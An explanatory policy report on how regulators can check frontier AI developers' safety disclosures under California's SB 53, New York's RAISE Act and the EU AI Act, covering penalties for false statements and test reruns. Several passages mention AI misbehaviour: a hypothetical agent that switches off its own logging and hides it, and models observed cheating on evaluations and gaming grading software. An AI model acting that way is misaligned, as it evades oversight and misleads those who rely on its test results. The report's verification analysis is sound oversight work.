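# How regulators can verify what AI developers report about safety

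## What developers report, and how a report can be wrong

A frontier developer, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. These models can write software, answer questions in biology or law, and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Frontier developers publish documents on what their models can do, what safeguards are in place and what has gone wrong. They first did so voluntarily, but governments have begun to require it. The developer still holds the model, runs the tests and keeps the logs, so a regulator who reads that a model cannot help anyone build a weapon is mostly relying on the developer's word.

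Tax offices and drug agencies also have to verify what the people and companies they oversee tell them, and the proposals for AI borrow from their methods. Five proposals recur: punishing false statements, repeating the developer's tests, inspecting random samples of its records, comparing its claims with incidents, and sending in outside auditors. How well each one works depends on the kind of statement the developer made and how it came to be wrong.

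### Who reports what to whom

California moved first with *SB 53* (2025), which has been in force since January 2026. It covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and puts heavier duties on large frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million a year. A large developer must publish a safety framework describing how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models, including the capability thresholds it watches for, its use of third parties and its protection of model weights (the numbers that hold what a model has learned). It must follow the framework, review it yearly and publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification. When it releases a model, it must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Catastrophic risk means the risk that the model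 contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The developer may put all this in the system card, the report that developers already publish with a model. Smaller frontier developers must publish only a short list of facts, such as the release date and the intended uses.

Developers also send the state two kinds of confidential report. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer sends the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally, for instance as AI agents (models that use software tools to work through a task in steps) that write and run the company's own code. Every frontier developer, large or small, must also report critical safety incidents, which the statute defines as a short list of grave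 events, within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident puts life in imminent danger, the developer must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page links to a confidential portal for both kinds of report. The California Legislature exempted both from public-records requests, and from 2027 the legislature itself will receive a yearly account of incidents in anonymized and aggregated form.

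Developers largely decide what goes into these documents. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing shortly before the governor signed the bill, notes that it sets no particular standards for the disclosures. The analysis also lists provisions removed to address opponents' concerns, including independent audits from 2030. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* compares the law with SB 1047, the broader bill that Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed, and reports that duties to disclose testing were also dropped. NTIA's *AI System Disclosures*, from the US government's telecommunications agency, considers discretionary disclosure less useful for accountability than standard, regular disclosure. A developer may also redact passages to protect trade secrets or security if it describes and justifies the redactions and keeps the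 full text for five years. This is the statute's only record-keeping duty, and it covers the redacted passages but doesn't mention the test logs behind them.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to implement the law, describes a bargain in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while government bodies verify. The statute describes disclosure in far more detail than verification.

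New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and repeats most of California's duties, often word for word, but differs in its deadlines and in the regulator's power over developers. *A. 9449*, the New York State Legislature's bill that rewrote the act, sends reports to an office within the Department of Financial Services and requires an incident report within 72 hours of the developer's determining, or having good reason to believe, that an incident has occurred. A developer needs the office's agreement to send its internal-use summaries on a schedule other than quarterly. The department has already set quarterly deadlines, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. A large developer may not operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement that names its main owners and its contacts. Infobae's *Nueva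 York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reports that the registration portal opened on November 10, 2026, and that a similar Illinois law, also due at the start of 2027, includes independent audits.

The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold, 10^25 operations, for general-purpose models with systemic risk. Article 55 requires providers of these models to evaluate them with standardised protocols that reflect the state of the art (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026, *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*). Providers report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. A voluntary code of practice sets out the duty in more detail. Developers who sign it write a safety framework and send the AI Office a report on each model that the duty covers.

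### Five kinds of claim, and a specimen report

Statements about safety in all these documents fall into five kinds, which leave different records. A measured result is the outcome of an evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. A claim about a safeguard's performance concerns how well a filter or a refusal works in use. A claim about procedure concerns what the company's staff and systems did. A record of incidents lists what went wrong in some period, or states that nothing did. An overall risk judgement is a conclusion based on everything else, for example that the model is safe enough to release.

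The four claims below come from an invented developer's report. A real company would put A and B in a system card, and C and D in the documents it sends to the state.

| Claim | Kind | Record that would prove it false |
|---|---|---|
| A. The model completed a simulated network attack in 3 of 10 attempts. | Measured result | The log of every run, with a different count of successes |
| B. At most one session in a million yields disallowed weapons help. | Safeguard's performance | Session logs, with a higher rate of disallowed answers |
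| C. The company monitored all internal agent sessions. | Procedure followed | Computing records of a session that is absent from the monitoring log |
| D. There was no reportable incident this quarter. | Record of incidents | An internal ticket or log of an event that meets the legal definition |

To refute claim A, a checker needs the log of every run the developer started, with transcripts and scores. If the log shows two or five successes instead of three, the claim is false. If it shows forty runs from which someone picked ten, the claim is at best misleading. Rerunning the test is a much weaker check, because three successes in ten attempts fit any true success rate between about 7% and 65% (at 95% confidence). An outsider who gets six out of ten has therefore not shown that the claim is false. The score also depends on the harness (the software around the model during the test, such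 as its tools, memory and time limits) and on elicitation, the effort testers put into getting the model to show its full ability. In *Evaluation Cards*, a community collection of test results, EvalEval asks developers to disclose seven details of the set-up: decoding (how the software picks each word), reasoning budget, output length, harness and version, context handling, test set, and number of attempts. Claim A gives only the number of attempts and a vague idea of the test set.

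Claim B is a rate, so a journalist who finds one session that yielded disallowed help has not refuted it. If users open 40 million sessions in a month, the claim allows for 40 such sessions. Refuting B requires session logs and a count of these sessions that does not depend on the safeguard. A developer that counts only the sessions its filter flagged leaves out the ones the filter missed, which are the ones the claim is about. Supporting B is also hard, because a reviewer who found none would still have to examine about three million randomly chosen sessions to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a million.

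A single unmonitored session would prove claim C false, so in principle it is the easiest of the four to refute. Finding such a session is hard because the monitoring log lists only what the monitor covered. The checker therefore needs a second list from another system, such as the job records of the company's computing cluster, and looks for sessions that appear there but not in the monitoring log. "Monitored" is also ambiguous, since it could mean that software stored a copy of each session or that a person read it.

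Claim D is false if any event described in the company's incident tickets, security logs or staff messages meets the legal definition, so it depends heavily on what counts as "reportable". California's 15 days run from discovery, so an event that nobody at the company noticed creates no duty to report. Claim D can then match the company's records and still be wrong about what happened. Neither state requires developers to report that they had no incidents, so a regulator that receives nothing can't tell from that alone whether a developer had no incidents or failed to report them.

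The specimen contains no overall risk judgement, because no single record could prove one false. Vishwarupe and colleagues separate descriptive claims, such as a test score, from normative ones, which assert that a model is safe enough or its safeguards adequate. A checker can test what a normative claim is based on. Suppose the invented developer's safety framework sets its danger threshold at success in half of all attempts, and the run log behind claim A shows six successes. A judgement of "low risk" would then be unsupported, although nobody has observed the risk itself.

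### Four ways to be wrong

Engineers at the invented company open a new computing cluster and forget to connect it to the monitor. Claim C is now false, but the person who wrote it believed it. This is an honest mistake. Both state laws ban materially false statements but exempt those made reasonably and in good faith.

Selective reporting can mislead readers without any false statement. Suppose the company tests its model with four harnesses, gets 3, 5, 6 and 8 successes out of ten, and reports only the 3. Claim A is accurate, but it gives readers the wrong idea of what the model can do. This can happen under the reporting duties because they call for summaries of assessments, and someone has to decide what a summary leaves out.

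A claim can also become outdated after the developer publishes it. Claim B may be true on the day of release and false six weeks later, when a new way to bypass the filter spreads online. Both states require a new transparency report when a developer deploys a new or substantially modified model, and both let the developer set out in its own framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial. A new bypass does not modify the model, so the developer does not have to publish a new report.

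A report can also be deliberately false, as when a manager reads an incident ticket, sees that it meets the legal definition, and signs claim D anyway. *Don't Trust the Process* (Paris, Moon and Guo, 2026) argues that developers in a race may be tempted to misrepresent how well a system performs or overstate their commitment to responsible practice, because careful development takes time and money. Outsiders' limited access makes this easier. The paper's argument is about incentives, and it does not estimate how often developers lie.

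The record that exposes an error often doesn't show its cause. A checker who finds an unmonitored session knows that claim C is false, but not yet why. Telling forgetfulness from fraud requires other evidence, such as drafts, messages and testimony from people who were there.

### How much an outsider can check

A claim has to be checkable before anyone can find it false. *From Claim to Check*, a study by Chaudhury at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), examined 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 model developers. Chaudhury used a six-field reproducibility rubric, built for the study, to assess whether a reader could validate each claim using only the information released with it. Only 21% of the claims, about 13, were directly verifiable. The most common problems were ambiguous wording, incomplete description of the test protocol, and no access to the context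 in which the developer ran the evaluation.

The specimen report has all three problems. "Monitored" in claim C is ambiguous. The report doesn't include the harness used for claim A. Claims B and D depend on logs that no outsider can see.

Chaudhury calls the study a proof of concept, which fits its small size. It covers 61 claims from 16 documents, fewer than four per document. Even if those claims were a random sample, the margin of error on the 21% figure would run from roughly 13% to 33%. The claims concern performance and reliability as well as safety, and the rubric is Chaudhury's own, so another reader with a different rubric might get a different share. The 21% also doesn't measure honesty, because a claim that outsiders can't verify may still be true.

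A companion study, Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance*, rated a larger set of 412 claims on a three-point scale. The claims came from 68 model cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and from 24 reports of the benchmark project HELM. The study found that 38.1% of all claims were well supported, compared with 26.3% of safety claims, and that 28.1% of safety claims had no substantiation. Hugging Face hosts models of every size, so these figures describe AI documentation in general more than the system cards of frontier developers, and the two studies' percentages measure different things. Still, the weakness of safety claims fits what Vishwarupe and colleagues call an evidential inversion, in which developers release less of the evidence for a claim when more depends on it. In their ranking, which is their own judgement in a position paper, ordinary benchmark scores do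 fairly well and conclusions about systemic risk come last.

Their main example is Anthropic's unusually open release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment, and the UK's AI Security Institute and another outside body evaluated the model. But key parts of the risk report remained redacted, and third parties could not reproduce the results that bore on safety. More generally, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that system cards often mention third-party evaluators only in the abstract, with almost no detail on their methods, although evaluators and developers sometimes publish more elsewhere.

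A regulator with a legal right to see run logs and session records could check more than Chaudhury's outside reader. It would have the access that reader lacks, and it could fill the gaps in an incomplete protocol if the developer kept its files. Ambiguous wording is harder to fix afterwards. If the developer never decided what "monitored" meant, an inspector with all the logs still cannot determine whether claim C is true.

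## The case for disclosure backed by penalties

One way to keep reports honest is to let each developer decide how to assess and limit the risks of its models, require it to publish its decisions and findings, and penalise it for false statements in what it publishes. California and New York have both chosen this approach.

### Why developers write their own rules

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at Governor Newsom's request, observes that AI companies have the most complete information about their models' capabilities and risks. An agency that drew up its own list of compulsory tests would have less information, and would probably have to ask the developers what to put on it.

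Such a list would also go out of date quickly. Bommasani and colleagues published a draft in March 2025 and the final version in June, by which time they judged that there was more evidence that models could help novices towards chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In May, for example, Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model needed them. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the think tank AEI, John Bailey treats mandated transparency as the right starting point for a technology that outpaces prescriptive rules. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* similarly describes the California approach as a way to gather evidence for later regulation without freezing the technology.

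Prescriptive rules can work, though. Bommasani and colleagues count building codes as a successful example. California limits the height of a household stair to 7.5 inches, and builders still put up homes every day. Engineers developed those codes through long trial and error, whereas the science of testing AI models is still immature. If that immaturity is the reason for leaving safety practice to developers, the reason will weaken as the tests improve.

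Publication also makes a developer's promises enforceable in court. Safety frameworks began as voluntary documents, and a developer that ignored its own framework broke no AI law. Under SB 53, a large frontier developer must comply with the framework it publishes, and because it wrote the framework, it has little basis to object that the rules are technically uninformed. Anthropic endorsed the bill and, according to La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, welcomed its reliance on disclosure instead of prescribed technical requirements. A company's preference for lighter regulation is weak evidence that such regulation works, but it may make cooperation more likely.

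The history of tobacco supports a rule against false statements but also shows its limits. In 1954, as Bommasani and colleagues recount, cigarette manufacturers paid for public statements that stressed scientific uncertainty, while research they had privately funded confirmed the danger. Lawsuits eventually exposed the internal evidence, and the 1998 settlement committed the companies to pay an estimated $200 to $240 billion over its first 25 years. A ban on materially false statements might have given a prosecutor grounds to act in the 1950s, but the proof was in company files that outsiders saw only decades later. Bommasani and colleagues don't attribute the same motives to AI companies, but they conclude that transparency alone is insufficient. They also want independent verification (including third-party evaluations), whistleblower protections, and a system for reporting harmful events.

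Carnegie's study by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, published 17 months later, also pairs trust with verification. It describes SB 53 as an answer to the dilemma that legislators may entrench bad rules if they act early but may leave the public exposed if they wait. Disclosure supplies evidence in the meantime, but California still needs to strengthen the organisations that evaluate models. Singer was a lead writer of both reports, so their agreement carries less weight. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the California report and co-wrote the Carnegie one, has since joined Anthropic.

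SB 53 contains little of the verification that both groups recommend. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's own suspicions. The law's text supports this criticism, since it lets the attorney general sue but gives no agency the right to inspect a developer's test logs or monitoring records. Newsom has since signed two more bills, which CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* describes as creating a framework for independent audits and a state registry of auditors.

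### What SB 53 prohibits

*Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, as reproduced by Public.Law, bans "materially false or misleading" statements by any frontier developer about the catastrophic risk that its models pose, or about how it manages that risk. It also prohibits large frontier developers from making such a statement about whether they implement or comply with their safety frameworks.

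The full text of California's SB 53, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets a civil penalty for false statements, but only for large frontier developers. A smaller developer that lies about catastrophic risk breaks the law but faces no penalty under this chapter.

The prohibitions cover a narrow range of subjects in almost any medium. The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, so a false claim about privacy or the quality of a model's medical advice would normally fall outside it. But the clause applies to "a statement" and isn't limited to the documents the law requires, so an interview, a blog post or a letter to Cal OES would seem to count.

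"Materially" excludes trivial errors. The act doesn't define the word, so courts may look to other areas of law. In securities law, the US Supreme Court held in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976) that an omitted fact is material if a reasonable shareholder would very likely consider it important in deciding how to vote. A safety report has no single obvious reader. A customer, a biosecurity official and a member of the public might care about different errors, so a court would have to decide whose judgement matters.

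The word "misleading" extends the rule to statements that are literally true. The invented company that tried four harnesses and published only the lowest score, 3 out of 10, would have reported an accurate score, but it could still violate the clause if that choice gave readers a materially wrong idea of the risk.

A developer isn't liable for a statement that was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances. If an executive sincerely believed a claim but never checked it, the statement may still be unreasonable, so the attorney general doesn't always need to prove a lie. The act doesn't specify who must prove good faith and reasonableness, though it does assign the burden of proof in its part on retaliation against whistleblowers.

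The exception was a late addition. The California Assembly's committee analysis lists it among the amendments that narrowed the bill, along with a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million. The maximum is now $1 million per violation, and the amount depends on severity. That maximum is about 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. The act also has no rule for counting violations. If a developer repeats a false sentence in a system card and three quarterly summaries, a court could count one violation or four. Only the attorney general can sue for this penalty, not a rival or an injured user.

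SB 53 preserves existing duties and remedies, so other laws still apply. Fraud law can apply to a developer that deceives an investor or a customer for gain, and consumer law covers deceptive marketing even on subjects unrelated to catastrophic risk. New York widened its consumer law in February 2026, and WilmerHale's *Governor Hochul Signs the New York FAIR Business Practices Act Into Law* (2026) notes that attorneys general in some other states have explored whether conduct involving AI could count as unfair. These laws probably fit a product advertisement better than a confidential summary for an emergency office, because no consumer reads the summary.

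### New York and the European Union

The final text of New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies California's clause and its exception. Article 101 of the European Union's AI Act instead lets the European Commission fine a provider that gives it incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a request.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU, Article 101 |
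|---|---|---|---|
| Who can face the penalty | Large frontier developers | Large frontier developers | Providers of general-purpose AI models |
| What must be true | Statements about catastrophic risk, its management, or compliance with the framework | The same | Answers to the Commission's requests for information |
| Fault | Exempt if in good faith and reasonable | The same | Intent or negligence |
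| Maximum | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Who enforces | Attorney general | Attorney general | European Commission |

The New York Legislature had passed a tougher bill in 2025. According to *Guide to the RAISE Act*, the bill set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and it covered omissions as well as statements. ARI adds that the bill would have barred developers from releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto it or replace the whole text with California's law, and MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) describes the compromise that followed. The final version drops the ban on risky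 releases and the express mention of omissions. It is stricter in one respect, because a careless false statement can now be a violation, whereas the earlier bill prohibited only knowingly false ones.

New York State Senate's *Section 1427* (2026), which covers violations, rules out private lawsuits under the act. The Senate's text also sets a small separate penalty of $1,000 for each day that a large developer leaves false information uncorrected in the ownership and contact statement it files with the state.

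The maximum European fine rises with a provider's turnover, and would be €600 million for a provider with a turnover of €20 billion. Because the rule also covers "incomplete" information, a provider risks a fine for leaving something out of an answer, as well as for refusing to answer. However, the rule on misleading information depends on the Commission asking the right question, and it wouldn't apply to a misleading remark in an interview.

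### The specimen claims in court

To win a penalty in California, the attorney general would have to show that a large frontier developer made a statement on a subject the clause covers, that the statement was false or misleading, and that the error was material. The developer could still rely on the exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. Winning a penalty would be harder for some kinds of claim than for others.

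Claim C, that the company monitored all internal agent sessions, is the easiest to prosecute. It describes the company's own past conduct, and one unmonitored session makes it false. Missing one session among millions may not be material, but failing to connect a whole computing cluster to the monitor probably is. Although the engineers who forgot the cluster acted in good faith, a court could find the claim unreasonable if no one compared the cluster's job records with the monitoring log before writing "all".

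The attorney general may not need the false-statement clause for this case. If the framework promised to monitor internal agents, failing to do so is a separate violation with the same maximum penalty, and the good-faith exception doesn't apply to it. If the framework never defined "monitored", the developer's best defence would be to argue that storing a copy of each session was enough.

Whether claim D, that there was no reportable incident this quarter, is true depends on the legal definition of a critical safety incident. Three of the four kinds involve actual death, injury or catastrophic harm. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Suppose a ticket records that an agent switched off its own logging and hid the fact. Competent lawyers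 could disagree about whether this "demonstrates materially increased" risk, so a developer that took careful advice before making claim D might be safe even if a court later disagreed. A manager who thought the ticket met the definition and signed anyway has no such protection, but the attorney general would need messages or testimony to prove what the manager thought. As with claim C, the attorney general also has a second route, because failing to report an incident is itself a violation.

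The run log would show whether claim A, 3 successes in 10 attempts, is correct. Whether an error was material would depend on how the developer used the number. If its framework sets the danger threshold at half of all attempts, the error would change the conclusion if the true count were six, but not if it were two. Selective reporting would be harder to prove, because the developer might say that it chose the harness closest to what a real attacker would use. The attorney general would then have to show that the choice was unreasonable or that the developer invented the reason afterwards.

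Checking Claim B, at most one disallowed answer in a million sessions, requires statistics. If the true rate were one in a million, a random sample of three million sessions would contain three such sessions on average, and seven or more only about 3% of the time. Finding seven would therefore be fairly strong evidence against the claim, provided that the reviewers agreed on what counts as disallowed weapons help. The clause does not expressly require correcting a figure that was true when stated but that a new bypass has made outdated. Repeating that figure after learning of the bypass would be much riskier, because it would be a new statement.

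An overall risk judgement is harder to challenge than any of these. Suppose the developer adds that its model poses a low risk of catastrophe. A year without a catastrophe is consistent with both a low risk and a moderate one. Bommasani and colleagues note that experts disagree on how probable severe harms are, so a wide range of judgements could pass as reasonable. In *Omnicare* (2015), a case about statements to investors, the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion isn't an untrue statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong, although it can mislead if the speaker leaves out important facts about its basis. If a California court reasoned in this way, the attorney general would need evidence that the developer didn't believe its judgement or left out such facts, for instance a message in which the head of safety called the risk high, or a run log with six successes.

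Nearly all of this evidence is inside the company, and SB 53 relies mainly on whistleblowers to get it out. The act protects employees who report a violation to the attorney general, if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed the unconnected cluster might not qualify, but California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves intact, could still apply.

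### Vagueness and silence

A rule that punishes false statements gives developers a reason to make fewer statements that anyone could prove false. A cautious lawyer might replace claim A with "the model showed limited ability to carry out network attacks", claim B with "harmful answers are rare", and claim C with "we monitor internal agents as appropriate", and might delete claim D, which neither state requires. These edits would lower the company's legal risk but make the report less useful to everyone else. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, warns that the clause gives companies an incentive to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all.

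The objection is a prediction about incentives, and comparing the wording of system cards from before and after January 2026 could test it. The structure of the law makes the prediction plausible. SB 53 encourages developers to disclose more than the minimum but doesn't require it, and every additional sentence on catastrophic risk falls under the clause. A developer that publishes a long, detailed risk report therefore takes on more legal exposure than a rival that publishes a short one. The good-faith exception reduces this difference, since a candid author who checks the facts has little to fear, but it also makes careless statements harder to punish.

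Supporters of the law can reply that it limits what developers can leave out by specifying what they must publish. A large developer's framework must address ten topics, and the developer must publish summaries of the risk assessments and their results for each new frontier model. Omitting a required document, or publishing one that doesn't comply, carries the same maximum penalty as a false statement. Developers also can't black out a passage just because it is awkward, since the law allows redactions only for listed reasons.

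This reply is stronger when a developer says nothing than when it says something vague. California requires the framework to describe how the developer "approaches" each topic, and a general paragraph might be enough. New York requires it to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic, which gives its attorney general a better argument that a vague framework doesn't comply. The New York office can also make rules, and might use them to define what counts as detail. Neither law requires claims as precise as those in the specimen. A summary that gives a test's result without the number of attempts may still comply.

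Specifying what a framework must contain also does nothing to raise the standard of the safety practice it describes. ARI points out that SB 53 allows a company to announce that it does essentially nothing about these risks because it considers them unimportant. A company can drop an inconvenient commitment by publishing a new framework. It must justify the change, but the act sets no test for the justification. The old framework still governs what the company did while it was in force, so a false claim of compliance from that period remains unlawful. After the change, the company only has to describe its weaker practice truthfully. ARI therefore wants a federal law to let agencies set minimum standards and hold companies to them.

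## The case for repeating the developer's tests

A regulator needs evidence to punish a false statement, and most of that evidence is in the company's files. Test results are a partial exception, because an outsider with access to the model can repeat the tests. Nobody outside the invented company can reconstruct last quarter's incidents without its records, but a government laboratory could run its model against the same simulated network and count the successes.

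Repeating a developer's tests also catches honest mistakes, which penalties for false statements do little to prevent. OpenAI published its test results for GPT-6 Astra, the most capable model it had broadly released, on September 3, 2026. On September 22, it revised the figures for HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, because the original evaluations had been misconfigured, according to the change log of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). A second laboratory with its own set-up would probably have got different numbers, prompting someone to look for the reason.

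### Rescoring, rerunning and building a new test

An outsider can reproduce a result at three depths. The shallowest is rescoring. The checker takes the transcripts (the full record of what the model wrote and did) from the developer's own runs and judges again whether each attempt succeeded. Rescoring costs little because nobody has to run the model again. It finds miscounts, faulty grading software and successes that the model got by cheating. CAISI (2025), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, built a tool in which three AI models read each transcript for cheating and rate their confidence in what they find. CAISI ran the tool on its old test logs and found agents that had come across the solutions or gamed the grading software. Human reviewers confirmed each case of successful cheating that CAISI reported.

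Rescoring works only if the file is complete, because ten transcripts picked from forty will look fine on their own. Rerunning the same test on the same model avoids this problem, because the checker produces its own transcripts. A rerun can reveal a misconfigured set-up, or a score that came from an unusually good or bad batch of attempts, but not a fault in the test itself. If the answers are on the internet and the model learned them in training, the checker will get the same inflated score as the developer.

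Finding that kind of error requires a new test of the same ability. ExploitBench measures how well a model turns a known software flaw into a working attack. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the model's launch, reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench but 39% on a version rebuilt without historical flaws. Memorised answers would explain the drop, but the rebuilt test may also be harder.

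A new test can also support a developer's claim. For *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security firm Irregular gave Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, tasks on real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Sol succeeded on 17% of the hard tasks and Astra on 39%, which fits OpenAI's statement that Astra is much stronger at cyber attacks. But a new test provides little information about the original runs. If a regulator measured a much higher success rate on its own simulated network, it would have reason to doubt claim A, but it couldn't conclude that the company had miscounted.

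### A rerun, step by step

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) describes its methods in enough detail to show how a rerun works. GLM-5.2, developed by the Chinese company Z.ai, is an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download it.

The checker first confirms that it has the model the developer reported on. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers. It chose a compressed version because that seemed to be the one Z.ai offers to users. With a closed model such as Astra, an outsider usually sends questions to the developer's servers and has to trust that the right version answers them. Versions do change, and OpenAI warns in Astra's system card that its comparison figures for older models may come from later versions and may differ from those it published at launch.

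Next, the checker sets the harness and the budget. CAISI used a basic agent from Inspect, open-source testing software from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). It also capped the number of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) at 1 million for some tests and 500,000 for others, giving less weight to tokens read than to tokens written. The cap can affect the result a good deal. AISI found that raising it changes a model's measured capability and how fast the best models appear to be improving. CAISI notes that its scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of its prompt, harness and budget. A lower score from a checker is therefore weak evidence that the developer exaggerated.

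CAISI reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores, one on graduate-level science questions and one on competition mathematics, to rule out errors in its own set-up. This is a sensible precaution for any checker, because if it can't reproduce an undisputed score, its own errors may explain a gap on a disputed one.

Whether to switch safeguards on or off depends on the claim being checked. To measure ability, the checker wants them off, because a refusal looks like a failure. When CAISI compared GLM-5.2 with closed American models, it switched off the developers' filters but left in place the refusals trained into the models. When it tested safeguards, it used the public versions. Claim A is about ability, but in the invented report the company doesn't say which setting it used.

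A checker who repeats a developer's tests has to put as much effort as the developer did into getting the model to perform at its best. On mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai that told the model to give an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score. Without that prompt, the test scores were 5–10% lower.

The checker needs a rule for scoring runs in which a model cheats, ideally written before the first run. The Decoder reports that in AISI's cyber tests, GPT-5.4 cheated in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%) and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%, without being prompted to. AISI has staff review transcripts by hand to make sure that cheating has not inflated its published capability results.

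Finally, the checker compares the two results and states the uncertainty. CAISI gives GLM-5.2's score on the science questions as 91.4%, plus or minus 2.0 points. According to Future Ethics' summary, a report by CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), found that evaluators often confuse a model's accuracy on the questions in a test with its accuracy on all questions of that kind, and calculate a margin that doesn't match the figure they report. When a checker reruns the same questions, the right margin is the narrower one, which covers accuracy on those questions only, because luck in the choice of questions affects both results equally.

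### Three successes against six

Suppose the regulator follows all these steps with the invented company's model and gets 6 successes in 10 attempts, where claim A reports 3 in 10. Fisher's exact test is a standard way to compare two small counts. It calculates how often chance alone would split the 9 successes in 20 attempts at least this unevenly if both sides had the same true success rate. That would happen about 37% of the time (p ≈ 0.37), so the gap could easily be due to chance. Researchers conventionally look for a figure below 5%. With the company's result at 3, the regulator would need at least 9 successes in its own 10 attempts to reach that threshold.

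Ten attempts on each side are too few for this purpose. If the true rate were 30% in the company's set-up and 60% in the regulator's, the comparison would reveal the difference only about one time in eight. The usual formula gives the number of attempts that each side needs for an 80% chance of detecting it:

n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.45 × 0.55) + 0.84 × √(0.3 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4)]² ÷ (0.6 − 0.3)² ≈ 42

Here 0.45 is the average of the two rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% convention, and 0.84 corresponds to the 80% chance. Fisher's test is more conservative than this approximation, so it requires a few more attempts.

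The regulator can't make up for the company's short test by running a long one. Even if the regulator knew for certain that the true success rate was 60%, an honest company running ten trials would still get three or fewer successes about 5% of the time. The regulator would know that the model was more dangerous than the report implied, but it would have only modest evidence that anyone had misreported.

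For safety, the true rate probably matters more than whether the company misreported it. If the company's framework sets the danger threshold at 50% of attempts, the regulator needs to know whether the true rate is above that. The regulator would need about 194 attempts to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true rate of 60% from 50%. Requiring a minimum number of attempts in the developer's original test would make later checks much more informative.

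Real tests can have as few attempts as the invented one. *The Last Ones* is AISI's simulation of a 32-step intrusion into a company's network. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 completed it in 2 of 10 attempts. Tech Jacks Solutions, which couldn't open AISI's page to confirm the figures, reports that Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts in April and about 6 of 10 in May. If the Mythos figures are right, the difference between them has the same p-value as the invented example and isn't enough on its own to rule out luck.

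### How honest choices change a result

More attempts reduce the role of chance, but two competent evaluators can still get very different results because they make different choices. The figures below all come from 2026.

| Model and test | Choice | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, ARC-AGI-3 puzzles | Standard harness | 62.7% |
| | Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, METR's time horizon | Cheating counts as failure | 11.3 hours |
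| | Evaluators discard attempts with cheating | 71 hours |
| | Cheating counts as success | Over 270 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra, biology troubleshooting | Refusals count as failures | 63.33% |
| | Refusals count as successes | 90.00% |

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games whose rules and goals the player has to work out. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs it, published both of Astra's scores on the same day. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between steps and compresses long histories. The choice of harness affected the score more than the amount of reasoning did. With its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter, well above its best score in the Standard harness. The better result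 also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

ARC Prize regards both scores as valid for different purposes. The Standard harness compares models from different companies on equal terms, while the Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. The higher score is usually more relevant to claims about danger, because a well-equipped attacker would also use those features. A developer that wanted its model to look harmless could publish the lower score, 62.7%, without reporting anything false.

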